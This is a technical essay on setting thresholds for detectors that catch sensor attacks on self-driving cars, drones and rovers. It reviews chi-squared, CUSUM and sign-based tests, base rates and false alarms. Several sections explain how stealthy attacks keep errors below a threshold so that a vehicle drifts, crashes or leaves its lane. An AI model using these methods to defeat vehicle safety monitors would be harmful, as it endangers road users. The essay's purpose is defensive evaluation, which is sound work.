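*Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (Tunga, Murguia and Ruths, 2017) describes a compromise that adds up z over a fixed number of recent frames. The threshold comes from the same formula, with m multiplied by the number of frames. For two quantities, five frames and a 1% false alarm rate, the threshold is 23.2, and the same attack pushes the sum past it by the fourth frame. But neighbouring windows share most of their frames, so false alarms tend to cluster.

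Lee, Cho and Min (2017), in *Attack-Aware Multi-Sensor Integration Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation Systems*, applied CUSUM to a simulated car that combined satellite and inertial positioning. When they shifted the satellite position by 10 metres, the alarm came at once. But their printed formula omits the allowance. It adds up absolute residuals without subtracting anything, so the sum can only grow. With a residual spread of 0.20 metres and ten readings a second, ordinary noise would push the sum past 10 metres in about six seconds.

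As Lee and colleagues acknowledge, a weak signal, lost data or a delay can also make the residual jump, and CUSUM can't distinguish these from an attack.

### When the noise is not Gaussian

Real errors often have fatter tails than a Gaussian distribution, meaning very large values are more common. Renganathan, Hashemi and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Tuning of Anomaly Detectors in Cyber-Physical Systems with Stealthy Attacks*, simulated a system with two measured quantities and a chi-squared threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate. The rate was 5% with Gaussian noise, as intended, but 29.81% with noise from a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails.

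That figure comes from one simulation and probably overstates the usual effect at this setting. It is close to 33%, the highest false alarm rate that any noise with the assumed covariance could produce. If the two residuals jointly followed a t distribution with five degrees of freedom and exactly the assumed covariance, the false alarm rate at a threshold z would be (1 + z/3)^(−5/2), or 6.4% at the 5% setting. By the same formula, the errors are much worse at lower target rates.

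| Target rate per frame | Chi-squared threshold | Actual rate with these fat tails |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.99 | 6.4% |
| 0.01% | 18.4 | 0.73% |
| 1 in 54 million | 35.6 | 0.17% |

At 15 frames a second, the target in the last row is one false alarm in 1,000 hours. With these tails, the car would have about 91 an hour. A Gaussian threshold can therefore look sound when tested at a 5% false-alarm rate and still be useless at the target rate.

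Renganathan and colleagues propose a threshold of m/A, which keeps the false alarm rate at or below A for any noise with the assumed mean and covariance. In their simulation, the threshold was 2/0.05 = 40, and the fat-tailed noise then caused only 0.83% false alarms. However, an attacker can hold the residual about 2.6 times as far from zero as under the Gaussian threshold without raising an alarm. At the rate in the last row, the threshold becomes 108 million, which is too high to be useful. With a spread of 0.20 metres in each direction, a position error of 2 kilometres would not raise an alarm.

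Knowing more about the noise allows a tighter threshold. *Higher-Order Moment-Based Anomaly Detection* (2020) also uses averages of higher powers of the residual, which describe the tails better than the variance does. *Generalized chi-squared detector for LTI systems with non-Gaussian noise* (Hashemi and Ruths, 2019) models the noise as a mixture of several Gaussian distributions. A mixture suits a car whose errors are usually small but occasionally large, provided the recorded data contain enough large errors to fit the model.

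### Reading the threshold off the record

The builder can also set the threshold without a model of the noise. For a 5% false alarm rate, the builder can sort the benign values and choose the one that only 5% of them exceed. Umsonst, Ruths and Sandberg (2021), in *Finite sample guarantees for quantile estimation*, worked out how much data this takes. With their most efficient method, 2,180 independent samples give 95% confidence that the actual rate will be between 4% and 6%, whatever the distribution of the noise.

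Successive frames are not independent, however. When Umsonst and colleagues took their samples in sequence from a CUSUM, 34.1% of the resulting thresholds missed the 4–6% band, when only 5% were meant to. They reduced this share to 4.64% by recording for longer and picking samples at random from the whole recording, using about 13,600 readings from a temperature-controlled heater. But the heater stayed near 40 °C throughout, while a car's surroundings keep changing, and random sampling can't make up for weather or roads missing from the recording.

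Confirming that a detector meets a low false-alarm target also takes much more data. The 3/*n* rule, also applied to LD3's perfect score, implies that a detector would have to run for about 3,000 hours without a false alarm to show that its rate is at most one per 1,000 hours.

Conformal prediction, a related method, corrects for sample size. With 999 benign tracks and a target of 1%, the builder takes the highest anomaly score in each track and sets the threshold at the 990th smallest of these scores. A new benign track then has at most a 1% chance of exceeding it. According to *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026), such guarantees hold for any distribution if the old and new data are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would leave their joint distribution unchanged. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor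 Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) notes that people still usually choose alarm thresholds by hand, and identifies exchangeability as the main obstacle for data that depend on time. Whole tracks come closer to meeting this condition than frames do, but tracks from a sunny motorway are not exchangeable with tracks from a snowy town.

Work on monitoring robots extends this to a threshold that changes during a task. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) uses 30% of the calibration runs, all of them successful, to find the average score at each moment, and the other 70% to find a normal run's largest deviation from that average. The resulting threshold limits false alarms per run instead of per frame. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) builds a similar threshold but treats its false alarm rate as approximate because it leaves out the correction for sample size. A threshold that changes over time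 could suit tracking, where a pedestrian's estimated speed is much less certain in the first few frames than after several seconds.

### From a rate to alarms per hour

At 15 frames a second, a detector that decides once per frame makes 54,000 decisions an hour. A false positive rate of 1% therefore produces 540 false alarms an hour. Limiting false alarms to one per 1,000 hours requires a rate of 1 in 54 million. A detector that judges ten objects separately in every frame needs a rate per object ten times lower to meet the same limit.

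These counts are of frames, and there may be fewer separate incidents. If natural errors last four frames on average, 540 false alarms an hour come from about 135 incidents. Merging the alarms from each incident makes the output easier to read, but 135 false alarms an hour is still far too many.

The builder should also count attacks and false alarms in comparable units. Some evaluations count a whole attack as detected if one of its frames raises an alarm, but count false alarms frame by frame. A detector that raised alarms at random in 1% of frames would then be credited with detecting 87% of attacks lasting 200 frames. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* cites two studies showing that such scoring makes near-random detectors look better than they are.

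### Waiting for a disappearance to last

Most misdetections are short, so requiring them to persist before raising an alarm can avoid many false alarms. If an attack hides a pedestrian, for example, the intrusion detector might raise an alarm only after the lidar or the image keypoints have shown an object for a set number of frames while the object detector has found nothing.

Suppose runs of misdetections follow an exponential distribution, as Jha and colleagues found in simulation. The other inputs here are illustrative: the runs average 4 frames, there are 200 of them an hour, and the camera takes 15 frames a second. The share of runs longer than *n* frames is then

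exp(−n / 4)

The 99th percentile is 4 × ln 100, or about 18 frames. If the detector raises an alarm on every run longer than that, 1% of the 200 runs each hour cause false alarms, which makes 2 an hour. To reduce this to one false alarm in 1,000 hours, only one run in 200,000 can exceed the threshold. The threshold must then be 4 × ln 200,000, or about 49 frames, which is 3.3 seconds. A car at 45 km/h travels about 41 metres in that time.

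An alarm that late may not prevent a collision, though the car can start braking before the detector confirms an attack. If the tracker uses rules like those of the research trackers, it will also have dropped the pedestrian long before the alarm.

Choosing the right wait requires knowing precisely how long the runs last. If the true average is 5 frames, the 49-frame rule causes 11 false alarms in 1,000 hours instead of one. If 2% of the runs come from partly hidden pedestrians and average 30 frames, it causes about 780, and the builder would have to wait almost 17 seconds to get back to one. Identifying partly hidden pedestrians and giving them a separate rule would be better.

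### The base-rate argument

Even with a low false positive rate, most alarms can be false if attacks are rare. People tend to overlook this effect of rarity when they judge a test. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) illustrates the mistake with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, for a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. Among a million people, the test correctly identifies 99 of the 100 who are sick and wrongly flags 9,999 of the healthy, so someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

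Bayes' rule gives the same result for intrusion detection:

P(attack | alarm) = P(attack) × TPR / (P(attack) × TPR + P(no attack) × FPR)

TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Axelsson applied the rule to a small computer network that produces a million log records a day. The network has two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so 2 records in 100,000 are part of an intrusion. Even if the detector catches every intrusion, only 66% of its alarms are real at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. With a more realistic true positive rate of 70%, that share drops to 58%. At a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, it is about 2% even with perfect detection.

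Axelsson's 2000 journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, adds research on operators in power stations, factories and ships. This research suggests that most people would stop trusting a device well before half of its alarms were false. In a survey that Umsonst and colleagues cite, 68.2% of the 460 anaesthetists who said they had deliberately switched off an alarm gave too many false alarms as a reason.

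PercepGuard's headline figures are a true positive rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 5% of tracks. At that rate, a car that tracks 500 objects an hour, an invented but modest number, would have about 25 false alarms an hour. Each alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.99/0.05, or about 20. That is substantial evidence, but the odds before the alarm are very low.

| Assumed share of tracks under attack | Chance that an alarm is a real attack |
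|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.002% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.000002% |

If 1 track in a million is under attack, the false positive rate has to drop from 5% to about 1 in a million before half of the alarms are real. Raising the true positive rate from 99% to 100% would make almost no difference.

### How common real attacks are

Nobody has published a reliable count of attacks on the perception of self-driving cars in service. The large research literature covers attacks that researchers can carry out in experiments, but it doesn't measure how often attacks happen on the road.

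Official sources add little. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, wrote around 2017 that it knew of no real-world vehicle cybersecurity incident that had affected safety, although researchers had shown that wireless access to certain vehicles was possible. That statement is old and covers vehicles in general. The regulator's later guidance, *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022), lists real-world incidents among its sources. Popular Science's *US government updates cybersecurity recommendations for vehicles* reported that the guidance treats sensor tampering as an emerging concern, but this is not evidence that tampering is common. In 2024, the regulator denied a request to investigate alleged remote attacks on a vehicle's electrical control system (*Motor Vehicle Defect Petition; Denial*).

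Better evidence exists for connected vehicles, but most of it concerns other targets. *Connected and Exposed* (2025) describes incidents ranging from taking control of a vehicle to stealing private data. *Towards Understanding and Characterizing Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Connected Vehicles through Real-World Exploits* (2026) found that 37.8% of the vulnerabilities it collected were in cloud platforms and 32.0% in infotainment systems. These percentages describe weaknesses that an attacker could use, so they don't give an attack rate either.

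People also interfere with driverless cars in cruder ways. Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* reported in December 2026 that one man was believed to be behind about 30 eggings in Denver since September. An egg on a camera lens is deliberate, but it would affect an anomaly signal much as mud would.

According to the same article, Waymo's cars had covered more than 270 million miles without a driver and were adding 4 million a week. If the company could establish that none of those miles included a perception attack, the 3/*n* rule would put the rate below about one per 90 million miles. That would be hard to establish, because a successful stealthy attack would probably be logged as an ordinary fault. The absence of public reports supports a low rate, but any estimate could be off by several factors of ten.

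A fleet-wide average may also be the wrong base rate. One person caused a cluster of incidents in Denver, and someone who tampers with a road sign or sets up a laser would also affect many cars in one place. Once investigators have confirmed an attack at a junction, the starting odds there are much higher, so the same alarm deserves more weight. The builder should therefore report how the conclusion changes across a range of base rates, as in the table, not just one.

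### Thresholds that change with conditions

A single threshold for all conditions is too loose in good conditions and too strict in bad ones. Suppose a position residual has a Gaussian spread of 0.20 metres in dry weather and 0.40 metres in rain, and it rains 10% of the time. A single threshold of 0.67 metres gives a false positive rate of 1% overall, but 93% of the false alarms come in the rain. Separate thresholds that each give a 1% rate would be 0.52 metres in dry weather and 1.03 metres in rain. Compared with the single threshold, they would let an attacker add less position error undetected in dry weather, but more in rain.

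The car should choose between the thresholds using evidence that an attacker can't easily change along with the signal. If the car relies on the camera alone to detect rain, an attack on the camera could loosen the threshold too. Each threshold also needs its own data, which is scarcest for the rarest conditions.

Changing the object detector's settings creates a similar problem. In fog, a car might accept boxes with lower confidence scores to avoid missing pedestrians, but it would then report more false objects. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews calibration methods, some of which adjust this confidence setting to guarantee a limit on missed objects, but few of the studies report how many false positives this adds. Each setting produces different benign noise, so the intrusion detector needs a separate threshold for each.

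### Combining signals

A detector that raises an alarm only when two signals both exceed their thresholds can have far fewer false alarms. If each signal falsely exceeds its threshold in 1% of frames and the errors are independent, both do so in 0.01% of frames, which gives about 5 false alarms an hour instead of 540. But if rain or a turning car often disturbs both signals, so that the second exceeds its threshold in 30% of the frames where the first does, there are 162 false alarms an hour. The detector also misses more attacks when it requires both signals. If each signal alone catches 90% of attacks and their misses are independent, the detector catches 81%.

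For a detector like PercepGuard, one alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by about 20, and a second, independent alarm of the same quality multiplies them by about 20 again. But if the second signal also raises an alarm on half of the benign tracks that the first flagged, its alarm only doubles the odds. The builder should measure this overlap on the benign record before adding a signal.

Correlation can also be useful. Let two residuals, each divided by its normal spread, have a correlation of 0.8. The chi-squared formula becomes

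z = (r₁² − 1.6 r₁r₂ + r₂²) / 0.36

If both residuals are 2, z is 4.4, because these signals normally rise together. If one is 2 and the other is −2, z is 40, far above the 1% threshold of 9.21. If the test treated them as independent, z would be 8 in both cases and neither would raise an alarm. Accounting for the correlation makes the test very sensitive to an attack on one of two sensors that normally have similar errors, but less sensitive to an attack that moves both in the same direction.

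### A cheap test followed by a stricter one

Some checks take too much computing power to run on every object in every frame. A residual test could run continuously and pass suspicious objects to a slower check, such as a pose estimator or a segmentation network. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* uses a similar arrangement for computer networks, in which a person reviews cases that fit no known label well enough. A moving car can't wait for a person's review, but it can often wait a few frames for a second test.

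If the first test flags 1% of benign frames and the second clears 99.9% of those, the system raises about one false alarm every two hours. The builder has to measure the 99.9% on frames that the first test flagged. A second test that makes few mistakes on ordinary frames may make many on flagged ones, because fog, glare and half-hidden pedestrians are more common in them.

The first test also limits how many attacks the pair can catch. If it detects 90% of attacks and the second test confirms 95% of those, the overall true positive rate is 85.5%, and no improvement to the second test can raise it above 90%. The first threshold should therefore be low enough to flag weak anomalies, even if that produces many false positives, as long as the second test can check them all in time.

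## What an attacker can do below the threshold

A threshold set on benign noise limits an attack but does not prevent it, because a detector that accepts an ordinary error will accept the same error from an attacker. A stealthy attack keeps the anomaly signal below the threshold. The harm it can do depends on the threshold and on how the driving software handles the errors that the detector accepts. A tracker largely averages out small errors that fall on both sides of the true position, but if they all fall on one side, they can add up to a metre or more.

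### Silent attacks and attacks that alarm at the usual rate

Hashemi and colleagues distinguish zero-alarm attacks, which never cross the threshold, from hidden attacks, which cross it only as often as benign noise does. They consider hidden attacks more potent because the error can be any size in the frames that raise an alarm.

A detector that has a false positive rate of 1% per frame and runs at ten frames a second raises about six false alarms a minute. A hidden attack could therefore include six very large errors a minute without changing the alarm rate. An attack that kept the detector silent for a minute would be suspicious, because a benign minute without alarms has a probability of only 0.24% (0.99^600) if frames are independent.

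The difference matters less at the rates a car needs. If a detector gives one false alarm per 1,000 hours, it is normally silent, and an attack that stays hidden can trigger only one alarm in that time. That alarm helps the attacker only if the software still uses the measurement that caused it. With a filter gain of 0.2, a single false position 5 metres from the estimate moves the estimate by 1 metre, or not at all if the filter discards the measurement. Discarding measurements is also risky, because an attack can sometimes make the filter reject a correct sensor.

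Hashemi and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the readings, the filter's estimate and the detector's settings, and who can cancel the natural noise and choose the residual exactly. Few real attackers could do all this, so the results are upper limits, which builders need to estimate the worst case.

### How small errors add up

For example, a filter might estimate a pedestrian's position along one line with a gain of 0.2. Without an attack, its residuals have a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, and the detector raises an alarm when a residual exceeds three standard deviations, or 0.3 metres. If an attacker holds every residual at +0.1 metres, the filter moves its estimate by 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 metres at each step. After 30 steps, which take three seconds at ten frames a second, the estimate is wrong by 0.6 metres and the detector has raised no alarm.

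The detector misses the attack because the residual is a measurement's distance from the filter's prediction, not from the pedestrian's true position. The first false measurement is 0.10 metres from the true position. The thirtieth is 0.68 metres away, but by then the prediction has moved 0.58 metres in the same direction, so the residual is still 0.10 metres. The prediction follows the false measurements because the filter is designed for measurement errors that average zero.

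When the attack stops, the next correct measurement is 0.6 metres, or six standard deviations, from the prediction. The detector finally raises an alarm, but the car may already have acted on the wrong position.

A CUSUM, which adds up deviations beyond an allowance, may not help. Suppose it uses the absolute size of each residual, measured in standard deviations, and the attack keeps each residual at 1. With an allowance of 1, the sum never grows. With an allowance of 0.9, it grows by 0.1 a step and reaches a threshold of 5 after 50 steps, when the estimate is wrong by a metre. The allowance can't go much lower, because the absolute value of Gaussian noise averages 0.8 standard deviations. Even at 0.9, benign noise would cause a false alarm about every 300 steps.

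A detector works better if it keeps the sign of each residual and runs one sum for positive errors and another for negative ones. Benign signed residuals average zero, so the allowance can be 0.5. The same attack then adds 0.5 to one of the sums at each step and reaches a threshold of 5 after ten steps, when the estimate is wrong by only 0.2 metres.

The builder can also calculate the largest shift that each test allows. If a CUSUM starts at zero and never passes its threshold, the residuals over *n* steps can add up to at most *n* times the allowance plus the threshold. The limit on the shift is therefore

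largest undetected shift = gain × standard deviation × (allowance × n + threshold)

For a test that checks each residual separately, the bracket becomes threshold × *n*. The table assumes independent Gaussian noise, and its false alarm figures are approximate.

| Test | Steps between false alarms | Largest shift in 30 steps | Largest shift in 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each residual against 3 standard deviations | 370 | 1.80 m | 6.0 m |
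| CUSUM on absolute residuals, allowance 0.9, threshold 5 | 300 | 0.64 m | 1.9 m |
| Two signed CUSUMs, allowance 0.5, threshold 5 | 470 | 0.40 m | 1.1 m |

None of these settings is usable on a road, because all three would cause a false alarm about once a minute or more often. To get one false alarm in 1,000 hours, the threshold has to rise to about 5.6 standard deviations for single residuals and about 16 for the signed CUSUMs. The largest undetected shift after 30 steps then becomes 3.3 metres with single residuals and 0.6 metres with the signed CUSUMs. The signed limit is still less than a fifth of the other, but a shift of 0.6 metres could make a pedestrian at the edge of the car's path appear to be just outside it.

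A real tracker also estimates speed, which the example leaves out. Several errors in a row in the same direction would make the pedestrian appear to be moving that way, so the position error could grow faster than in the example. The builder should repeat the calculation with the car's own filter.

### RoboTack and the importance of timing

Jha and colleagues built RoboTack to test whether errors that look like noise can cause a crash. RoboTack alters the images from one camera so that the tracker misjudges the nearest vehicle or pedestrian. The object appears to leave the car's path, enter it or disappear. Jha and colleagues tested RoboTack on Apollo 5.0, which used two cameras and a lidar, in a driving simulator.

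The researchers based the attack's limits on their own ten-minute measurement of the object detector's noise. RoboTack kept the false shift in each frame within one standard deviation of the average position error, and the number of consecutive altered frames within the 99th percentile of the lengths of natural misdetection runs. It generally needed only 4 to 20 frames to move an object to its false position, and then held it there. It started an attack only when it predicted that the car would lose a dangerous amount of stopping room.

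RoboTack caused a crash in 299 of 568 runs (52.6%). Altering the images in the same way, but starting at a random time and continuing for a random number of frames, caused a crash in 29 of 568 runs (5.1%).

| Real object and false impression | Median altered frames | Crashes with chosen timing | Crashes with random timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead seems to disappear | 48 | 31.7% | 4.4% |
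| Vehicle ahead seems to leave the lane | 65 | 17.3% | 2.8% |
| Crossing pedestrian seems to disappear | 14 | 82.6% | 10.4% |
| Crossing pedestrian seems to leave the lane | 32 | 84.1% | 3.5% |

The median frame counts are for attacks timed by RoboTack. Jha and colleagues summarise the results as 84.1% for pedestrians and 31.7% for vehicles, but each figure is the higher of two results. Pooling the runs gives 83% and 22%. The researchers attribute the difference between pedestrians and vehicles to the lidar, which detected vehicles at distances where it failed to detect pedestrians and so gave the camera less support in the pedestrian scenarios.

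RoboTack could also make a parked vehicle or a pedestrian beside the road appear to enter the car's lane. This forced emergency braking in 94.6% of the runs with a vehicle and 78.5% of those with a pedestrian. Attacks launched at random times forced it in about half of the runs in each case, so timing mattered less when the aim was to make the car brake.

Timing made a tenfold difference for crashes. An error that would be harmless for most of a drive is dangerous in the few seconds when the car has little room to stop. This is a reason to run slower, stricter checks on objects near the car's path whenever the stopping margin is small.

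#### What RoboTack leaves open

The researchers counted a crash whenever the safety margin fell below 4 metres, which is broader than the usual meaning of the word. They used this threshold because the simulator halted when objects came closer than that. This margin is the distance the car can travel without hitting anything, minus its stopping distance under comfortable braking. Harder braking might have prevented a collision in some of these runs.

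Jha and colleagues also didn't run a separate intrusion detector. They inferred that RoboTack would escape detection because its errors fell within the noise distributions. This inference is strong for a detector that checks each frame or the length of each gap, but weaker for one that looks at the whole sequence, since a series of errors can be unusual even when each error is ordinary. If RoboTack shifts a box by one standard deviation in the same direction for 20 frames, the signed CUSUMs in the table would reach their threshold after ten, but they would miss an attack that needs only four frames. A lasting disagreement between the camera and the lidar, which the noise measurements didn't cover, could also expose the attack.

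A detector with a practical false alarm rate would have allowed longer gaps than RoboTack used. In the earlier illustrative example, the 99th percentile of disappearance lengths was 18 frames, but a detector had to wait 49 frames to limit false alarms to one per 1,000 hours.

The attacker in these experiments had the driving software's source code and could alter the live camera feed. Camera attacks may have much less effect when the attacker knows less. *What Would Trojans Do?* (Hallyburton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studied attackers who control one sensor's data but know neither the driving software nor the positions of surrounding objects. It found that camera-only attacks had minimal effect on safety when the car also used lidar, because the fusion software relied on the lidar for three-dimensional positions. Attacks on the lidar could still cause emergency braking or collisions.

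The two results are compatible because RoboTack did best where the lidar contributed least, and its attacker knew far more than the other study's attacker. Neither result gives a general crash rate for camera attacks, because that rate depends on how each car combines its sensors. Hallyburton and colleagues also tested a monitor that checks for disagreement between sensors. The monitor reduced the success rate of attacks that add false objects to below 20%.

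### Testing for errors that all point the same way

Several detectors check for runs of residuals with the same sign, which the scalar attack relies on. If benign residuals are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance that 30 in a row share a sign is 2 × 0.5^30, or about 1 in 540 million.

*Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (Bonczek, Gao and Bezzo, 2020) uses two statistical tests that don't require all the residuals to have the same sign. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks a window of recent residuals by absolute size, then adds up the ranks of the positive and negative residuals separately. For a window of 30, the ranks add up to 465, so each sum should be about 232, with a standard deviation of 49. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the test raises an alarm if either sum falls below about 107. In the scalar attack, this would typically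 happen after about 15 steps, when the estimate is wrong by 0.3 metres. By the end of the attack, the negative sum is zero.

An attacker could balance the ranks and still leave a pattern, such as residuals that climb steadily from negative to positive. Bonczek and colleagues therefore also count runs, which are stretches where each residual is larger than the last or each is smaller. A window of 30 random residuals has about 19 runs, while a steady climb has one. The count does not help against the scalar attack, because it leaves out residuals that equal the previous one.

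Neither test measures how large the errors are, so Bonczek and colleagues combined both with a detector that limits error size. They tested the combination in simulation and on a small ground vehicle.

*Memoryless Cumulative Sign Detector for Stealthy CPS Sensor Attacks* (Bonczek and Bezzo, 2020) describes a simpler detector, CUSIGN, which needs only two counters. It checks whether the chi-squared measure is above or below a reference value, such as its median. One counter goes up by one for each value above the reference and down by one for each value below it, but never below zero. The other does the reverse. A counter that reaches its threshold raises an alarm and resets to zero, and too many alarms indicate an attack. With a threshold of 3 and the median under benign noise as the reference, the first counter raises an alarm about every 12 steps on benign noise. In the scalar attack, the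 measure is above this reference at every step, so the counter raises an alarm every three steps.

CUSIGN uses the chi-squared measure, which squares the residual and so discards its sign. Errors of +0.1 and −0.1 metres give the same value. An attack whose errors were all positive but varied in size like benign noise would pass CUSIGN but fail the signed-rank test.

A defender can also filter the residual. With the earlier settings and independent noise, Hashemi and colleagues' low-pass filter would catch the scalar attack after about 16 steps, because it lets a constant error through. However, they note that an attacker could then add rapidly changing errors, which the filter suppresses.

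#### Natural errors that keep the same sign

Runs of errors with the same sign, like runs of misdetections, are far more common when natural errors persist. With independent errors and ten frames a second, a run of at least 30 errors with the same sign would occur about once in 30,000 hours of tracking. If each error has a 90% chance of having the same sign as the one before, perhaps because a bag or a parked car hides one side of the pedestrian, such runs would occur about 170 times an hour (0.1 × 0.9^29 per step). Bonczek and colleagues assume that noise is independent and averages zero, so a builder should measure how long natural errors keep the same sign before using their thresholds.

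Attacks can also be too short or too weak for these tests. Four equal signs occur by chance 12.5% of the time, so a sign test provides little evidence of an attack that moves an object in four frames. A weak attack might add a bias of one-fifth of a standard deviation to the natural noise. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the signed-rank test would raise an alarm in only about 7% of windows of 30, though a long recording would reveal the bias. The bias would move the estimate by 0.12 metres in 30 steps instead of 0.6, so the test would still have reduced the harm by four-fifths.

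### Undetected drift in drones and rovers

Detectors that compare a vehicle's motion with its commands have the same weakness. In *Out of Control*, Dash, Karimibiuki and Pattabiraman (2019) tested stealthy attacks on drones and small rovers protected by control invariants, an extended Kalman filter, or both. These detectors add up the differences between predicted and measured angles over about two seconds. The researchers assumed the attacker could tamper with the readings and run code on the vehicle.

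Under attack, a real drone on a 50-metre flight strayed 11 metres from its path without triggering the control-invariant detector. It strayed 8 metres when the Kalman filter detector was running, either alone or with the control-invariant detector. A real rover on a 36-metre route strayed 9 metres with both detectors running. Running both gave no more protection than the stricter one alone, since an attack that stayed within the tighter limit also stayed within the looser one.

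Another drone model had a threshold of 5.6 degrees, compared with 60 degrees for the drone above. In simulation, an attacker could push it 4 metres off course over 50 metres without being detected. This supports the case for more accurate motion models. But the deviation was still about a third as large with a threshold less than a tenth as large, and the thresholds applied to different angles on different drones, so the builder can't assume that tightening a threshold will reduce the deviation in proportion.

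On a simulated flight of 5 kilometres, the deviation exceeded 100 metres. The journal version, *Stealthy Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles Protected by Control-based Intrusion Detection Techniques* (Dash, Karimibiuki and Pattabiraman, 2020), extended the tests to eight vehicles, three of them real, and reported a deviation of more than 160 metres. The earlier paper says the deviation grows almost linearly with distance. But if a deviation of 11 metres over 50 metres grew in proportion, it would reach 1,100 metres over 5 kilometres. Short tests are therefore a poor basis for predicting the deviation on a long journey.

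A car has less room for error than a drone in open air, but its lane and map give it more to check its position against. Two of the findings apply directly to cars. The attackers could learn a vehicle's thresholds from data recorded on five to seven missions, so the defence shouldn't depend on keeping the threshold secret. The models were least accurate when a drone changed modes, such as when it began to land, so Dash and colleagues suggest a separate threshold for each mode. A car could similarly use a tighter threshold on a straight road than in a sharp turn.

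### When natural noise gives the attacker more room

Sensor noise can also increase the effect of an attack. In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) studied how far false satellite positions could move Apollo's position estimate, which also uses lidar and inertial sensors. For each ten-second stretch of a recording, they searched for the false positions that would move the estimate furthest.

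On an artificial recording without sensor noise, the largest shift an attacker could cause below the threshold was 7.6 centimetres. On a four-minute recording of a real drive, 71% of the stretches allowed a shift of less than 50 centimetres, but 14% allowed more than 2 metres. A shift of about 0.9 metres is enough to take a car off a local road.

The large shifts occurred when the software's own estimate and the lidar's position were both uncertain. A more uncertain prediction makes the filter accept larger errors and raises the Kalman gain, so the estimate follows more of each error. With the variances from the first pedestrian example, the gain is 0.25 and the residual's expected spread is 0.20 metres. A chi-squared test at the 5% level accepts residuals up to 1.96 times that spread, so one accepted false reading can move the estimate by at most 0.10 metres. If the variance of the prediction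 rises from 0.01 to 0.09 square metres, the gain becomes 0.75, the spread becomes 0.35 metres, and one accepted false reading can move the estimate by up to 0.51 metres.

Once the estimate has moved far enough, the correct lidar positions look like outliers. The chi-squared test, which is meant to exclude bad measurements, then rejects them, and nothing remains to correct the false satellite signal. Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect.

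Their FusionRipper attack waits for such a period. On six recordings of real driving, attacks of up to two minutes pushed the position estimate far enough to take the car off the road in at least 97% of attempts, and into the oncoming lane in at least 91.3%. These figures use the attack settings that worked best on each recording. When the researchers chose the settings from earlier data, as a real attacker would have to, the average success rates were 84.2% and 80.7%. All these results come from recorded data, so no car actually left the road.

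A defender can watch for the same conditions. The software already calculates its own uncertainty, and a series of rejected lidar positions is a useful anomaly signal. An outdated map or heavy rain can also cause one, so the builder has to measure how often this happens without an attack. LD3's comparison with lane lines helps because it uses neither the satellite receiver nor the lidar.

### How much of this would work on a road

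The 2025 survey by Zhang and colleagues suggests that many physical attacks would have less effect on the road than in experiments. An attack that succeeds against one component may not change how the car drives. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localization that they examined, researchers had tested only four against sensor fusion.

Precision is a particular problem for stealthy attacks. In the scalar example, the attacker must control each residual to within a few centimetres. Weather, lighting and aiming errors disturb a physical attack, and the attacker rarely knows the car's exact sensors and software. Zhang and colleagues put the precision of satellite spoofing at about a metre in many cases. Shen and colleagues found that inaccurate spoofing reduced FusionRipper's success by less than 4%, so an attack that waits for a favourable moment may need less precision than one that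 must stay within the noise at every step.

It is also hard to keep an attack working over many consecutive frames. If a patch fools the object detector in 90% of frames and its failures are independent, it has a 23% chance of working for 14 frames in a row, RoboTack's median for making a pedestrian disappear. The chance falls to 0.6% for the 48 frames needed to hide a vehicle. A tracker may ignore a single reappearance, so an attack doesn't always need an unbroken run, but each gap gives the car another chance to recover and the intrusion detector more evidence.

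Nearby objects are also harder to fake or hide convincingly, because they fill more of the image and return more lidar points. The driving software can block an attack in ways that a simplified test misses. One published attack relies on the software predicting that a parked car will move. Apollo makes no predictions for stationary objects, so the attack would probably not affect Apollo.

Some attacks, however, need little precision. In a demonstration on recorded data, Zhang and colleagues changed a car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker dropped the car's track and started a new one, which was too short to predict where the car would go. The attack didn't need to move the car's box, so a detector that monitors only position residuals would miss it, but one that counts class changes within a track could catch it.

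Zhang and colleagues suggest looking for the irregular errors that attackers leave because their attacks lack precision and continuity. They add that this works only if the builder can separate those errors from benign variation, so it depends on a good benign record. It also offers little protection against an attacker who can alter data inside the car. RoboTack changed the camera feed directly, so it wasn't limited by poor aim, bad weather or a patch that works in only some frames. The builder should assume that such an attacker can achieve the full undetected shift.

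## Testing a detector against an attacker who knows it

If an attacker can keep errors below the threshold, a test has to measure how much harm those errors can do. A detection rate can't show this, because it depends on which attacks the tester chose. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026) tested five learned intrusion detectors for a car's internal network in a lane-keeping simulation, with the detectors set to raise alarms on 1% of normal samples. They flagged between 61% and 99.9% of samples when an attack sent random values, replayed old readings or froze the reading. They flagged at most 2.4% of samples in a stealthy attack on the car's reported position in its lane. That attack moved the car 1.25 metres from its intended path, past the lane edge at 0.9 metres, and kept it outside the lane for 9.2 of the attack's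 9.6 seconds.

The stealthy attack used only recordings of normal network traffic. A version that also used the vehicle's physics and the detector's statistics moved the car no further, so keeping the design secret would not have helped.

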